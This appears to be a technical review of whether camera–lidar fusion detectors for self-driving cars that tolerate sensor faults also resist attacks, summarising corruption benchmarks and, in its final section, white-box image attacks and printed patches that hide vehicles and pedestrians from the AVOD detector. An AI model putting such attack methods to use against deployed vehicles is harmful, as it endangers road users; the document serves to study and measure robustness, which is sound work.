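# Whether tolerance of sensor failure predicts the robustness of camera–lidar fusion detectors to attack

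## How fusion detectors, sensor failures and attacks are defined and measured

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that takes camera images and a laser scan of the same moment and returns a 3D box for each object it finds, such as a car, pedestrian or bicycle. Each box has a category and a confidence score. Self-driving vehicles need these boxes to plan a path. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) called combining the two sensors a de facto standard for 3D object detection.

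Developers fuse sensors to improve accuracy and to ensure that a vehicle that loses one sensor still has the other. The second reason often extends to deliberate interference. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the driving dataset used for testing in much of this research, cites earlier work for the view that several kinds of sensor provide redundancy "in the face of sabotage, failure, adverse conditions and blind spots".

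A benign sensor failure is one that nobody caused on purpose. It may be a corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or dropped lidar points, or a missing modality, where all data from one kind of sensor are absent. An attack is a change to the scene or the sensor data that someone chose because it makes the detector fail. Whether tolerance of benign failures is evidence of resistance to attacks depends on how the detector combines its sensors and on what the tests for each measure.

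### From sensor data to boxes

A camera records edges, colour and lighting, which makes it good at telling a cyclist from a signpost. It is poor at measuring distance, because a pixel records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. A lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses, which gives accurate 3D positions for a sparse set of points but little information about what the points belong to. The lidar on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, an accuracy of about 2 cm and a range of at most 70 m.

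*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes the layout that most recent detectors share. Separate networks, called backbones, process the raw camera and lidar data. The image backbone turns each picture into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of learned numbers that each summarise a small region, and the lidar backbone does the same for the points. A fusion step combines the two sets of features, and a detection head converts the result into boxes. In recent models the head is usually a transformer decoder, which starts from a set of queries, each a vector for one possible object. Attention updates each query with a weighted average of the fused features, where the weights depend on how well each feature matches the query. A small network then computes a box, a category and a detection score from each query.

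Fusion detectors differ mostly in where they combine camera and lidar data. Data-level fusion adds features from one sensor to the input of the other. PointAugmenting, for example, attaches image features to the lidar points before a lidar-style network processes them. Feature-level fusion merges learned features from both backbones inside one network. Decision-level fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their outputs, as Baidu's Apollo driving platform does. In decision-level fusion, a bad image can corrupt only the camera detector's list of objects, and the merging rule determines how much that affects the final output. In the other two designs, image and lidar values enter the same computation well before the network predicts any boxes. Cheng and colleagues note that contemporary models mainly use feature-level fusion. The detectors that matter most for comparing failure and attack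 also use it.

Two of the detectors are called BEVFusion. Liu, Tang and colleagues built the one known as BEVFusion-MIT (*BEVFusion*, 2022), and Liang and colleagues built BEVFusion-PKU. Both combine camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of feature vectors around the vehicle.

The difficult step in BEVFusion-MIT is getting camera features into the bird's-eye-view map. For every cell of the image feature grid, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances, from 1 to 60 m in steps of half a metre. It places a copy of the feature at each distance along the camera ray, scaled by that distance's probability. Six cameras with grids of 32 by 88 cells give about two million points per frame, which the network pools into ground squares, 0.4 m wide for example. The lidar features only need flattening along the height axis. The network then stacks the two maps,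 and a few convolutional layers blend them, partly to compensate for small misalignments caused by wrong depth estimates. The detection head then predicts each object's centre, size, rotation and velocity. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because older methods, which looked up an image feature for each lidar point, used under 5% of the camera features with a 32-beam lidar.

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from lidar. Its network predicts a heatmap of likely object centres from the lidar map, and the highest local peaks become the queries. One decoder layer turns each query into an initial box using only lidar features. The network projects that box onto the camera image, and a second decoder layer gathers image features near the projected centre, with Gaussian weights that decrease with distance, and outputs the final box. An object outside every camera's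 view skips the image step and keeps its initial box.

TransFusion's proposals come mainly from lidar, but the full model also uses images to choose them. It projects image features into the bird's-eye view, computes a second heatmap from the combined map, and averages the two heatmaps before it picks the queries. This helps with objects that return few laser points. Images therefore affect both the choice of candidates and their refinement, though the camera mostly corrects proposals from lidar. In BEVFusion-MIT, neither the lidar map nor the camera map depends on the other before they are blended.

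BEVFusion-PKU keeps the camera and lidar streams the most separate before fusion. Liang and colleagues wanted a camera stream that works without lidar input, so they train each stream separately, then stack the two feature maps and fuse them with a convolution. Finally, they multiply each feature channel by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the channels' averages over the whole map.

### The nuScenes dataset and its two scores

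Nearly all the relevant results come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and was recorded with six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Human annotators drew 3D boxes for every half second of footage, about 1.4 million in all. Rain appears in 19.4% of the annotated frames and night in 11.6%. *OmniScene* (2025) still describes nuScenes as a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning.

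Annotators boxed an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. Objects that only the cameras recorded are therefore missing from the ground truth, and a detector gets no credit for finding them.

The main score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as a match if its centre lies within a distance $d$ of a real object's centre on the ground plane. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the curve that this trade-off traces, leaving out the region where either value is below 10%. The mAP is the plain average of forty AP values, one for each of the ten object classes $c$ at each of four matching distances $d$ (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres):

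$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{40}\,\sum_{c=1}^{10}\;\sum_{d\,\in\,\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \text{AP}(c, d)$$

Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over the older measure, box overlap, because a small position error on a pedestrian or bicycle reduces the overlap to zero.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP. The other half depends on five mean errors $e_k$ over the matched boxes, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing.

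$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\Big)$$

Higher is better for both scores, and papers usually report them as percentages. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar-only detector with a camera-only one, and their results show how the scores behave and what each sensor does well.

| | PointPillars (lidar only) | MonoDIS (camera only) |
|---|---|---|
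| mAP | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| NDS | 45.3 | 38.4 |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| AP, cars | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| AP, pedestrians | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| AP, bicycles | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| AP, traffic cones | 30.8 | 48.7 |

The mAP values are nearly equal. MonoDIS has a lower NDS mainly because a single image gives little information about distance or speed. Its velocity error exceeds 1, so the velocity term adds nothing to its score. PointPillars detects almost no bicycles, which are thin and return few laser points.

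Both detectors are old, and detection from lidar alone has since become far more accurate than detection from cameras alone. Liang and colleagues tested a version of BEVFusion-PKU that borrows its lidar stream from TransFusion. It reached an mAP of 67.9 on the validation set with both sensors, 64.9 with the lidar stream alone and 22.7 with the camera stream alone. The last two figures are single-sensor baselines.

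Losses in mAP and NDS are not interchangeable. If a fault or an attack hides objects but leaves the remaining boxes as precise as before, a fall of 20 points in mAP lowers NDS by 10. mAP also hardly changes when an attacker hides one particular car, because it averages over many objects. For attacks on a single object, Cheng and colleagues therefore report that object's detection score, and they count a box as a detection only if its score is above 0.3. They do use mAP for a patch on the road, but they compute it on seven categories in 245 frames of one scene, so those values are not comparable with scores for the full validation set.

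### Three kinds of loss

Let $f$ be a detector, $x$ the images, $l$ the lidar points, $y$ the true boxes and $D$ the distribution of driving scenes. Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the detections get worse. In practice, papers report the drop in mAP or NDS over a whole dataset, but the definitions have the same structure.

The corruption loss is an average over scenes and over a distribution $C$ of benign changes $c$:

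$$R_{\text{corr}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,l,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\ell\big(f(c(x,l)),\,y\big)$$

This follows the definition in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, where $C$ approximates how often each corruption occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly, so the paper uses a designed set of 75 corruptions, in five levels of severity, as a stand-in. Any such score depends on how its corruptions were chosen.

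The missing-modality loss involves neither an average over faults nor a search. Each scene has exactly one altered input, in which a fixed placeholder $x_0$ replaces the images (or an empty scan replaces the lidar points):

$$R_{\text{miss}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,l,y)\sim D}\;\ell\big(f(x_0, l),\,y\big)$$

Experimenters also choose what replaces the data from a failed sensor. Bai and colleagues set the image features of a dropped camera to zero, but they note that a vehicle aware of the failure could switch off the fusion step instead. These are different experiments, because only the second assumes that the vehicle detects the fault.

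Many tests fall between the corruption loss and the missing-modality loss. Liang and colleagues remove the front camera, remove every camera except the front one, or freeze half of the camera frames. They also cut the lidar field of view to 180 or 120 degrees, or delete the lidar points on randomly chosen objects.

For the attack loss, the average over faults gives way to a maximum:

$$R_{\text{att}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,l,y)\sim D}\;\max_{(x',l')\in A(x,l)}\;\ell\big(f(x',l'),\,y\big)$$

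The set $A(x,l)$ contains every input that the attacker may produce from the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) calls the specification of this set the attack model. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning without an attack model.

Engineers have distinguished average from worst-case performance for some time. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 of 2020 defines corruption robustness in contrast to adversarial robustness. The survey also reports a dissenting view that testers with limited resources may do better to check specific changes, such as rotation or cropping, in specific risk scenarios than to verify a network against every small adversarial change. That approach is sensible for natural changes but less reassuring when the risk scenario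 includes an attacker.

Nobody can compute the maximum loss under attack exactly for a large network, so an attack experiment gives only a lower bound on it. Printed patterns widen the gap between the measured loss and the maximum, because one pattern has to work across many frames. The best single pattern on average can never do more damage than a fresh pattern for every frame.

### What attackers may do

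Attack models differ in what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each input value affects the output. Cheng and colleagues use a white-box attack, tracing detection scores back through the network to adjust a pattern step by step. A black-box attacker lacks that access and relies on the model's outputs, a substitute model or general knowledge of how such detectors work. White-box attacks are the natural way to test the worst case, but they may overstate what a roadside attacker without inside knowledge could achieve.

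An attack's reach depends on its perturbation budget, the limit on how much it may change the input. The classic budget in image recognition allows a change to every pixel but keeps each change below a small $\varepsilon$, so that a person would hardly notice. This budget is better suited to mathematical analysis than to modeling attacks on the road, because an attacker would need access to the camera's data stream.

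An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern that covers part of an image or object and is optimised to mislead a detector. If $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the pattern, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is $x' = x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern can use any printable colour, and the pixels outside the patch don't change. Cheng and colleagues chose to attack through the camera because an attacker needs little more than a printer to make a patch.

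Lidar attacks need more equipment. An attacker can detect the laser pulses with a photodiode and send back false ones with a laser diode, which adds points to the scan where there is no object. Other attackers place specially shaped objects in the scene whose ordinary reflections mislead the detector. For these attacks, the budget limits the number and position of the false points, or the size and shape of the object.

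A single-sensor attack alters either the camera data or the lidar data, but not both. Redundancy should help most in this case, because the other sensor's data remain accurate.

### Level, ranking and bound

The claim that tolerance of benign failures predicts robustness to attack can mean three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others. $R_{\text{clean}}$ denotes the loss on unaltered data.

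The level claim is that a tolerant detector loses little under attack, so if $R_{\text{corr}}$ or $R_{\text{miss}}$ is close to $R_{\text{clean}}$, $R_{\text{att}}$ is too. People seem to assume this when they are reassured about a detector's security by its good results with noisy cameras. One detector that tolerates noise but performs very poorly under a patch attack is enough to refute the claim as a general rule.

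The ranking claim is weaker. It holds that the more tolerant of two detectors is also the more robust, whatever the absolute losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detector A loses 2 points of mAP to noise and 30 to a patch, while detector B loses 6 and 40. The ranking claim is true in this case, and a developer could correctly choose A from the noise test alone, but the level claim is badly wrong. Testing the ranking claim requires several detectors under the same corruptions and the same attack, and a handful of models can only support a tentative answer.

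The bound claim concerns single-sensor attacks. It says that an attack on one sensor costs no more than losing that sensor, which for an attack on the camera means

$$R_{\text{att}}^{\text{cam}}(f) \le R_{\text{miss}}^{\text{cam}}(f).$$

If the loss from a missing camera were an upper bound on the loss from any camera attack, a small missing-camera loss would guarantee a small attack loss, and the level claim would follow for that sensor. The bound assumes that an attack can do no worse than make the camera useless, a condition already faced by a detector that manages without the camera. An attacker who controls every pixel can always submit the blank placeholder image, so for that attacker the attack loss is by definition at least as large as the missing-camera loss, and the bound holds only if no image is worse than a blank one. An attacker limited to a small patch cannot blank the camera,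 and for this attacker the definitions do not settle which loss is larger.

The right-hand side of the bound could also be either the fusion detector with its camera input removed or a separate detector trained only on lidar. BEVFusion-PKU's single-sensor baselines are of the second kind. If the bound held for them, no attack on the cameras could lower mAP by more than 3.0 points, from 67.9 to the lidar-only 64.9. For an attack on the lidar, the bound would allow a loss of 45.2 points, which makes it a very weak guarantee.

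## How fusion detectors perform when a sensor fails or its data are corrupted

Datasets such as nuScenes come from carefully maintained research vehicles, so they contain few of the faults that an ordinary car meets. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected examples of faulty data from real driving and wrote software that reproduces them on any clean dataset, one fault at a time. Such faults are rare on the road, but Yu and colleagues apply them to the whole dataset to see how detectors behave in the extreme case.

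The benchmark simulates seven faults. In the three lidar faults, the scan covers only the 180 or 120 degrees in front of the car, the scan contains no points, or each object has a 50% chance of losing all its points, as can happen with a black car in the rain. In the two camera faults, whole images go missing or mud covers the lenses. To make the mud realistic, the team photographed dots sprayed on transparent film against a white background and pasted them onto the driving images. The last two faults create mismatches between the sensors. In one, the recorded angle of each camera is wrong by 1 to 5 degrees and its recorded position by up to a centimetre. In the other, either the camera or the lidar keeps delivering an old frame, each in its own test. Accuracy fell in proportion to the share of old frames, so the benchmark fixes that share at 50%.

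Yu and colleagues also propose the criterion that, when one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other sensor. If it does worse, they argue, developers should go back to decision-level fusion. That design still works when a sensor is lost, but it is hard to train as a whole and has three modules to maintain. The criterion is close to the bound claim, but it concerns benign failure instead of attack.

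### Camera faults and lidar faults

The 2023 workshop version of the paper adds BEVFusion-PKU to the original's three fusion detectors and includes two single-sensor detectors for comparison, CenterPoint (lidar) and DETR3D (cameras). The table gives the share of clean mAP that each detector keeps on nuScenes, averaged over the lidar faults and over the camera faults.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Kept under lidar faults | Kept under camera faults |
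|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 56.8 | 41% | – |
| DETR3D (camera only) | 34.9 | – | 50% |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 43% | 87% |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 47% | 73% |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 44% | 98% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 46% | 97% |

Lidar faults reduced every fusion detector's accuracy by more than half, while camera faults barely affected TransFusion and BEVFusion-PKU. Although the cameras worked perfectly during the lidar faults, the fusion detectors kept only a slightly larger share of their accuracy than CenterPoint, which has no cameras. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a second large driving dataset, the three original fusion detectors kept 46 to 48% of their accuracy under lidar faults and 94 to 99% under camera faults.

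The average lidar results look better than the individual ones because they leave out the case with no points. TransFusion's mAP falls from 66.9 to 29.3 with a 180-degree scan and to 20.3 with a 120-degree scan. With an empty scan, TransFusion, PointAugmenting and MVX-Net all score zero. DETR3D reaches 34.9 from the cameras alone, so all three fail the criterion.

Some fusion detectors also tolerate camera loss much less well than the best ones do. With only the front camera working, TransFusion still has an mAP of 64.4, but PointAugmenting falls from 46.9 to 31.6 and MVX-Net from 61.0 to 17.5. MVX-Net depends heavily on both its cameras and its lidar.

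Yu and colleagues suspect that TransFusion tolerates camera faults mainly because images have little effect on it. Adding the cameras raises its NDS by only 1.5 points, so losing the information they provide cannot by itself lower the score much. This explanation is plausible, but the tests do not establish it. The drop would also be small if images strongly influenced the network but it had a sensible default for blank ones. In that case, misleading images could do much more harm than if images had little effect.

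The 2022 version also reports that all methods did worse with muddy lenses than with missing images, but its averages show the opposite for the fusion detectors. MVX-Net scores 45.5 with mud and 32.7 with missing cameras, and TransFusion scores 65.5 and 64.9. The workshop version does not include this claim.

### What fine-tuning adds to separate streams

BEVFusion-PKU's camera stream needs no lidar input, so the detector could in principle keep working from images when the lidar fails. Liang and colleagues tested this with restricted scans, after first fine-tuning the detectors on data with the same fault.

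With a 180-degree lidar scan, BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 46.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 27.8 for its lidar stream alone and 31.1 for TransFusion using both sensors. With a 120-degree scan, the scores were 41.5, 19.0 and 21.0, respectively. BEVFusion-PKU therefore found many objects that only the cameras could see.

The workshop paper by Yu and colleagues, which shares several authors with the BEVFusion-PKU paper, reports scores for the same 120-degree fault, apparently without the fine-tuning. BEVFusion-PKU reaches 21.1, hardly more than TransFusion's 20.3. If the two papers differ only in this respect, fine-tuning doubled BEVFusion-PKU's score and added less than a point to TransFusion's. Separate streams allow a network to learn to work from the cameras, but it apparently does so only after training on data that include the fault.

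The test with missing object points supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues report scores with and without adding the simulated fault to the training data, which they call robustness augmentation. Without it, BEVFusion-PKU scored 40.8 and TransFusion 38.1. With it, BEVFusion-PKU rose to 50.3 and TransFusion fell slightly to 37.2, a difference of 13.1 points. The abstract's claimed lead of 15.7 to 28.9 points over the state of the art is the gain over the lidar-only versions of the same detectors.

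The two papers also label one pair of scores differently. Liang and colleagues report an mAP of 34.6 and an NDS of 53.6 for the lidar-only version of TransFusion in the test without augmentation, while Yu and colleagues report the same scores for the version with both sensors. One of the labels is probably wrong, so TransFusion's mAP with both sensors could be either 34.6 or 38.1.

BEVFusion-PKU lost little accuracy under camera faults. It scored 65.9 without the front camera, 66.2 when half the camera frames were old, and 65.1 with only the front camera. All three scores are above the 64.9 that its lidar stream achieves alone, so the detector meets the criterion of Yu and colleagues. With only the front camera, however, it lost nearly all of the 3.0 points that the images had added.

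### One sensor removed entirely

A test that leaves one camera running still gives the detector some image data. Two 2026 papers report what happens when all data from one kind of sensor are missing.

In *SB-BEVFusion* (May 2026), Essl, Moscati and colleagues modify BEVFusion-MIT so that it can run on either sensor alone, and retrain the original for comparison. In *Repair Before You Fuse* (September 2026), Thai, Ly and colleagues list scores for several other detectors with all cameras or all lidar points removed. They measured MoME themselves and took most of the other scores from earlier publications. The last four rows of the table are single-sensor baselines from Liang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

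| Detector (mAP on nuScenes) | Both sensors | Cameras blanked | Lidar blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 60.4 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, retrained | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.2 | 42.4 |
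| *TransFusion's lidar-only version* | – | 64.9 | – |
| *CenterPoint, lidar only* | – | 56.8 | – |
| *DETR3D, camera only* | – | – | 34.9 |
| *BEVFusion-PKU, camera stream* | – | – | 22.7 |

When the lidar is blank, TransFusion, SparseFusion, UniTR and BEVFusion-MIT detect almost nothing. UniBEV, CMT, MetaBEV and MoME, which were trained to cope with missing or degraded sensors, score at least as well as DETR3D.

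When the lidar scan is empty, TransFusion has few useful locations to search for objects, because its queries come largely from lidar. BEVFusion-MIT still has an intact camera map, yet its mAP is only 1.1, probably because the layers after fusion had never received an empty lidar map in training and could not produce boxes from the camera map alone.

With the cameras blank, whether a detector passes the criterion depends on the baseline. Nearly all beat CenterPoint, but none reaches the 64.9 of TransFusion's lidar-only version. BEVFusion-MIT drops 10.5 points, which suggests that the camera is more than a minor supplement. SB-BEVFusion reaches 64.5 from lidar alone with much the same network, so the lidar features seem to contain enough information, and the original fusion layers seem to use them poorly without images.

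SB-BEVFusion gets its improvement by giving the camera and lidar maps the same number of channels, averaging them when both are present, and passing on the available map unchanged when one is missing. Essl and colleagues then train the layers after fusion for three epochs on a shuffled mixture of data from both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone. Skipping the average assumes that the vehicle recognises the fault.

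### Graded corruption of the data

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten corruptions to nuScenes at three levels of severity. Three affect only the images (darkness, excess brightness and missing frames) and two affect only the lidar (randomly deleted points and fewer laser beams). The other five affect both sensors: fog, snow, motion blur, and misalignment in space or in time. For example, fog reduces visibility to 300, 150 or 50 m, and the beam corruption leaves the lidar with 16, 8 or 4 of its 32 beams.

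Their summary measure is the resistance ability. Let $M_{c,s}$ be a detector's NDS under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $M_{\text{clean}}$ its NDS on clean data.

$$\text{RA}_{c,s} = \frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{RA}_c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\text{RA}_{c,s}, \qquad \text{mRA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\text{RA}_c$$

With $N = 10$, the mean resistance ability is the plain average of thirty ratios. It corresponds to the corruption loss $R_{\text{corr}}$ when the distribution $C$ gives equal weight to thirty chosen conditions.

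Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors and found that CMT kept 86.5% of its NDS on average, SparseFusion 83.4%, BEVFusion-MIT 83.0%, TransFusion 82.4% and DeepInteraction 79.5%. These figures are much higher than the 43 to 47% of mAP that Yu and colleagues found under lidar faults, but part of the difference comes from the choice of score, since NDS falls more slowly than mAP when a detector misses objects. Under Yu's lidar faults, TransFusion keeps 44% of its mAP but 71% of its NDS.

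MultiCorrupt shows the same imbalance between the sensors. When camera frames were missing, four of the five detectors kept 95 to 99% of their NDS and DeepInteraction kept 84%. When the number of laser beams was reduced, the five kept between 63 and 79%. CMT did best in that test and TransFusion did worst.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute CMT's lead to two things: it keeps the data from each sensor separate until the object queries read them, and it is trained with randomly missing sensors. They argue that SparseFusion does well because it has a detection branch for each sensor, that TransFusion suffers from lidar damage because it starts its queries from the point cloud, and that DeepInteraction suffers because the two sensors influence each other early in the network. These explanations are reasonable, but the comparison cannot confirm them because the five detectors differ in many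 respects. SparseFusion's score of zero with a blank lidar also casts doubt on how independent its branches are.

Training a detector to handle missing sensors helps less when sensor data are corrupted. Essl and colleagues tested SB-BEVFusion on five of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions, and its mean resistance ability was 0.768, compared with 0.749 for BEVFusion-MIT. That gain is small beside the rise in mAP from 1.1 to 20.0 with a blank lidar. With only four laser beams left, SB-BEVFusion's NDS was 0.319, compared with 0.305 for the original. Tolerating a missing sensor and interpreting corrupted data appear to be different abilities, even without an attack.

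### Damage that costs more than a missing sensor

Thai and colleagues address sensor data that are corrupted rather than missing. They take a trained detector, freeze its weights, and insert small networks where the fusion step reads the camera and lidar features. These networks learn corrections that improve the final detections. On KITTI-C, a benchmark with twenty corruptions at five severities, the method raised one detector's average precision on cars under corruption from 73.65 to 77.01.

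Thai and colleagues applied the repair method on nuScenes to MoME, a 2025 detector that sends each object query to a camera specialist, a lidar specialist or a joint one. MoME has the best score in the table above when the lidar is blank. The repair raised its mAP by 2.3 points when the lidar scan covered only 120 degrees, and lowered it by 0.3 when there was no lidar. They conclude that the repair makes better use of the remaining evidence but cannot replace a missing sensor.

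Their more important result comes from testing the unmodified MoME under lidar crosstalk, interference between laser scanners that adds false points to the scan. Crosstalk at the second level of severity reduced MoME's mAP from 71.2 to 10.8, a drop of about 60 points. Removing every lidar point reduced it only to 42.4, a drop of about 29 points.

The bound claim rules out this kind of result for attacks, but here it occurred without one. A detector designed for sensor failure did far worse with false points from random interference than with no points at all. The result covers only one detector and one corruption. BEVFusion-MIT and DeepInteraction have published scores of about 67 and 68 under crosstalk, averaged over five severities, and most detectors evidently handle the corruption well. But one counterexample is enough to show that accuracy with a blank sensor is not always a lower bound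 on accuracy with a faulty one.

### Faults in both sensors

Yu and colleagues damage one sensor at a time, so the other is always available as a backup. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds cases where both sensors are faulty. Six of its sixteen corruption types pair a camera fault (lost views or lost frames) with a lidar fault (fewer beams, crosstalk or incomplete laser echoes). Its resilience score is the same ratio as the resistance ability. The table shows the share of clean NDS that each detector keeps under one of these pairs.

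| Detector | Cameras lost | Fewer lidar beams | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 71.7% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| IS-Fusion | 69.2% | 47.4% | 38.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 62.0% | 45.4% | 33.8% |
| SparseFusion | 66.3% | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| TransFusion | 71.5% | 39.8% | 37.9% |

CMT handles the loss of lidar beams much better than the other detectors, but its performance drops the most when the cameras fail too. This suggests that CMT uses images to make up for the missing lidar data, so its tolerance of lidar faults depends on working cameras. For TransFusion and SparseFusion, also losing the cameras causes almost no further drop, which is consistent with their making little use of images to begin with.

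The table omits BEVFusion-MIT because some of its scores in MSC-Bench are probably copies of others. Its scores for the three lidar faults are 30.25, 44.14 and 45.29, and practically the same numbers appear when those faults are combined with either lost cameras or lost frames. Camera loss alone lowers this detector's NDS by more than a third, so it is unlikely to have almost no effect when added to a lidar fault.

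### Fixed severities and averages

These benchmarks are useful for finding out which faults a detector can tolerate, but they are limited as evidence about attacks because the experimenters choose the damage before they know how any particular detector will respond to it. Mud spots land at random places, the camera shifts in a random direction, and randomly chosen objects lose their laser points. The experimenters never use the detector's output to change the input in ways that make the result worse. Beemelmanns and colleagues mention adversarial attacks in their review of earlier work, and Hao and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues that covers both natural and adversarial robustness, but neither group tests any attacks.

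Fixed severity levels can also miss the point where a detector breaks down. In tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion-MIT's NDS falls from 0.648 in light fog to 0.598 in medium fog and 0.345 in heavy fog. Most of the loss occurs somewhere between 150 and 50 m of visibility, where the benchmark has no other test point. Hao and colleagues also find a sudden drop at the highest severity level for fog and for temporal misalignment.

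Averaging over corruptions makes individual failures look less severe. MoME's mean mAP over 21 corruptions is 62.2. Without the crosstalk result it would be 64.8, so a near-total failure under one corruption lowers the average by less than three points. The average may be a fair summary of performance under benign faults if crosstalk is rare, but an attacker who can cause crosstalk will choose it rather than a random corruption.

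Another weakness of a ratio to the clean score is that it rises when the clean score falls, as Thai and colleagues point out about their own results. Their repair raised MoME's NDS ratio under sensor failures from 85.9% to 86.3%, but the average NDS under those failures rose by only 0.04 points. Most of the ratio's increase came from a fall of 0.35 points on clean data.

### Why scores from different benchmarks do not compare

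Thai and colleagues use published scores only as context and base their claims on detectors they ran themselves, because benchmarks differ in their corruption methods, severity levels, trained weights and evaluation software. MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench show how much these differences can affect scores. Both start from the same clean NDS for five detectors and define fog by the same three visibility levels. The table gives the share of clean NDS that each detector keeps.

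| Detector | All corruptions, MultiCorrupt | All corruptions, MSC-Bench | Fog, MultiCorrupt | Fog, MSC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 86.5% | 67.2% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| SparseFusion | 83.4% | 60.1% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 83.0% | 54.9% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| TransFusion | 82.4% | 60.1% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepInteraction | 79.5% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

The overall scores are lower in MSC-Bench partly because it includes the paired faults. The fog results should agree, and they do to within two points for four detectors, but they differ by 17 points for DeepInteraction.

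Benchmark results differ more for camera loss. Yu and colleagues find that TransFusion keeps 98% of its NDS with five of the six cameras removed. In MSC-Bench it keeps only 72% on average across tests with two, four or five cameras missing, even though fewer cameras are missing on average. TransFusion therefore tolerates camera loss in the first benchmark, but that claim is questionable in the second, possibly because the two teams used different placeholders for the missing images.

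The order of the detectors also differs between the two benchmarks. CMT comes first in both, but BEVFusion-MIT is third of five in MultiCorrupt and last of six in MSC-Bench, where its scores are doubtful. This matters for the ranking claim because the benchmarks differ on whether BEVFusion-MIT or TransFusion is more tolerant.

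## Attacks on fusion detectors through one sensor or both

Unlike the designers of corruption benchmarks, researchers who study attacks look for the change that harms a particular detector most, or one that exploits how fusion works in general. Most of the basic experiments on camera–lidar fusion date from 2021. They differ mainly in whether the attacker can alter the images, the laser scan, or an object in the scene that appears in both.

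### Attacks through the camera

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked whether lidar protects a fusion detector when an attacker can change only the images. They trained AVOD, an open-source detector from 2017 that fuses the learned features of both sensors, on KITTI, a driving dataset older than nuScenes. In their white-box attack, they edited stored images and left the matching laser scans untouched. They excluded detectors such as Frustum-PointNet, which finds objects in the image first and only then examines the laser points in that direction, because anything that fools the image stage of such a detector defeats all of it.

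To make an object disappear, they searched for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that lowers the detector's confidence in every candidate box around the object:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{b\in B} C(x+\delta,\,b)\;+\;\epsilon\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Here $C$ is the confidence in box $b$ and $B$ is the set of candidate boxes. The second term keeps the change small. The attack hid 94% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected, and 97% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. A second attack, which made AVOD report objects that did not exist, succeeded about 90% of the time. Park and colleagues allowed false objects only where the scan contained some laser points, since a simple filter could remove boxes without any. Inventing an object required a much larger change to the image than hiding one.

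Those attacks change pixels across the image, which an attacker on the road could hardly do, so the team also optimised a single patch to work on any vehicle. It hid 64% of the vehicles, while a patch of random noise covering the same area of each vehicle hid none. Because the two patches differed only in their pattern, a test with random noise would not have revealed the vulnerability to the optimised one.

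To find the cause, Park and colleagues took 600 samples and paired each image with the laser scans of the others, 360,000 pairs in all. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the scan, so it evidently relies mostly on lidar. Yu and colleagues suspected the same of TransFusion. But although an unrelated image did little damage to AVOD's detection, a small optimised change to the matching image hid nearly every object. Park and colleagues call the image input an "Achilles' heel" because it can still override the lidar.

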